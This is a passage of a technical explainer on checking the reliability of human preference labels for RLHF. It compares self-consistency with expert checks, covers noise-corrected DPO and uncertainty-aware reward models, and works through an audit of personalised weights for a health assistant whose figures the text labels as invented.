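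The formula also assumes that a rater is either careful both times they answer a question or careless both times. If attention varies independently between the two occasions, the formula should use the square of the probability that the rater is careful. For the rater with 86% agreement, the estimate of that probability then rises from 80% to about 89%.

The usual alternative is to have an expert check some of the rater's work. In the same model,

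agreement with expert = 1/2 + care × alignment / 2

Alignment is the average of 4 × (p − 1/2) × (q − 1/2) across answer pairs, where p is the probability that a careful rater prefers answer A and q is the probability that the expert does. If p and q are both 75% on every pair, alignment is 0.25. A perfectly careful rater would then agree with the expert 62.5% of the time, and a rater answering at random would agree 50% of the time, so telling the two raters apart takes many checks. With wobble at 0.1, the same careful rater would match their own answers 95% of the time.

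Self-consistency gives more information per item than expert checks when 1 − wobble is greater than alignment. In this example, expert checks would need roughly 13 times as many items for the same precision (0.9² / 0.25²). Expert checks give more information when nearly everyone agrees. If the rater and the expert would each pick A 98% of the time, alignment is 0.92, slightly above the 0.9 for 1 − wobble.

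Liu and colleagues estimate that expert checks would need about 100 to 500 items per rater on three of four public preference datasets, even under favourable assumptions. The fourth, in which most preferences were clear, would need far fewer.

However, a rater who always prefers the longer answer is perfectly self-consistent. Including a few clear cases whose answers experts agree on would help catch this. Such cases matter even more if the developer pays raters according to their self-agreement, as Liu and colleagues suggest, because a simple rule like "pick the longer one" would earn the full bonus with little effort.

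### Training with errors and uncertainty

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adjust the training penalty for labels that flip at random. If e is the flip rate,

corrected penalty = [(1 − e) × penalty for the recorded label − e × penalty for the opposite label] / (1 − 2e)

Suppose the model scores the answer a person really preferred 0.4 higher than the other. If no labels are flipped, the penalty is 0.51. If 15% are flipped, the corrected penalty is 0.43 when the label is right and 1.00 when it is wrong. Weighted by 85% and 15%, these average 0.51, the same as without flips, so the errors no longer bias training.

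Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40% of the training labels and tested this on a small language model that wrote positive film reviews. On a scale where a fully positive review scores 1, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and the corrected version 0.99, the same as DPO with clean labels. When they trained a reward model first, the correction raised the final score from 0.78 to 0.94. If e is the fraction of labels flipped, the method needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as much data as training on clean labels, or 25 times as much when 40% are flipped.

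The theory assumes that the developer knows the flip rate, but in practice Chowdhury and colleagues tune it. A developer could estimate the rate by repeating questions, but only if they separate errors from weak preferences. If 60% of people prefer A and the developer attributes all the disagreement to a 40% flip rate, the corrected model will treat A as everybody's choice. The method also can't correct wording effects, and a single flip rate won't fix errors that are more common on some questions than others.

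Developers can also make the system more cautious where the reward model is uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes earlier methods that train several reward models and use their average score, their lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. The paper recommends a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) explains the reason for caution. If two answers have nearly equal scores but one score is much less certain, the answer with the more certain score is the more reasonable choice.

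For example, suppose answer A has an average score of 1.1 with a variance of 0.5, and answer B has an average of 1.0 with a variance of 0.05. Subtracting the variance leaves A with 0.6 and B with 0.95, so B ranks higher. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) derives error bounds for the reward parameters when raters differ, and uses them to pick the answer with the highest cautious estimate.

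None of this detects an error that the raters share, because reward models trained on their answers will all repeat it. The uncertainty estimates can also fail as the system changes. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026), which gives uncertain scores less influence in training, warns that its estimates may become less reliable if the system's outputs move far from the data used to calibrate them.

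### An audit with invented numbers

The results in this example are invented. A developer wants an assistant to adapt its answers on health questions to each user. The value model's three parameters are the user's weights on brevity, detail about risks, and reassurance. Under the plan, the assistant can change how much detail it gives about risks but can never leave out a serious risk. Leaving one out would be a high-stakes use, and the developer has no evidence from real choices.

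The developer sets two criteria. For each parameter, the ICC for absolute agreement, averaged over three sessions, must have a 95% interval entirely above 0.90. A model fitted to the first two sessions must also predict the third well enough to close at least two-thirds of the gap between a simple baseline and the lower end of the noise ceiling. A recovery check on simulated people gives correlations of at least 0.95 for all three parameters, so the developer goes ahead.

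The developer recruits 200 people for three half-hour sessions, a month apart. Of these, 180 return for the second session and 160 for the third. On pairs repeated within the first session, the 40 people who later dropped out had matched their own answers 80% of the time, compared with 83% for those who stayed. Dropout therefore makes the results look slightly too good. Between sessions, answers match 80% of the time after one month and 79% after two, so there is little sign of drift.

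| Weight | Reliability of one session | Reliability of three-session average (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 0.85 | 0.94 (0.93 to 0.96) | Pass |
| Detail about risks | 0.82 | 0.93 (0.91 to 0.95) | Pass |
| Reassurance | 0.40 | 0.67 (0.56 to 0.75) | Fail |

Repeat agreement is 80%, so the lower end of the noise ceiling is also 80%. Always predicting the most popular answer is right 66% of the time, so the pass mark is about 75%. The model is right 77% of the time, and 78% when the developer removes the individual reassurance weights, which apparently added more noise than information.

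The developer accepts the brevity weight, but only for users who have answered questions in three sessions. A single session's reliability of 0.85 is below the threshold, so the assistant starts new users near the group average and adapts as they answer more questions.

The weight on risk detail also passes, and the assistant uses it within the plan's limits. The developer would need to observe what users read and how they act on it before letting the assistant shorten serious warnings.

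The reassurance weight would need about 14 sessions to reach 0.90, so the developer looks for another fix. Some of the reassuring answers expressed sympathy, while others told the user not to worry. Most participants liked the sympathy and disliked being told not to worry, so their fitted weights depended on which kind came up more often in a session. The recovery check missed this because the simulated people responded to both kinds the same way. The group average depends on the same mix, so it isn't a safe substitute. The developer leaves reassurance out of training, splits it into two features, and tests them on 60 new people in three ten-minute sessions.

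*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* paid participants $14 an hour for a task of about 30 minutes. At that rate, the first session costs $1,400, the second and third together cost $2,380, and the follow-up costs $420, excluding staff time and platform fees. The repeat sessions cost more than the first, but a single session would not have shown that the reassurance weight was unreliable.

### Reporting and re-testing

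A report on the tests should let other people judge whether the parameters suit the intended use. It should state:

- the questions, including how many were repeated and how difficult they were
- the interval between sessions
- how many people dropped out or were excluded, and how consistent they had been until then
- each parameter's reliability, with the formula and a 95% interval
- accuracy in a later session, alongside the baseline and the noise ceiling
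- the date of the next test.

*Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026) notes that reliability coefficients are only one way to measure consistency. The report should therefore also give the noise in each parameter's own units, such as life years per dependent, so readers can see whether an error of that size would change the system's decisions.

The developer should schedule the next test based on the longest interval tested so far. The invented audit covers two months, so it doesn't justify relying on the weights for a year. The developer could re-test a sample of users after two months and double the interval each time the parameters pass, but should test sooner if the questions, the users or the assistant change. The assistant might also change what its users want, so each re-test should include some people who haven't used it. If the weights have shifted only among users, the assistant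 may be the cause, and the developer should investigate before training on the new answers.
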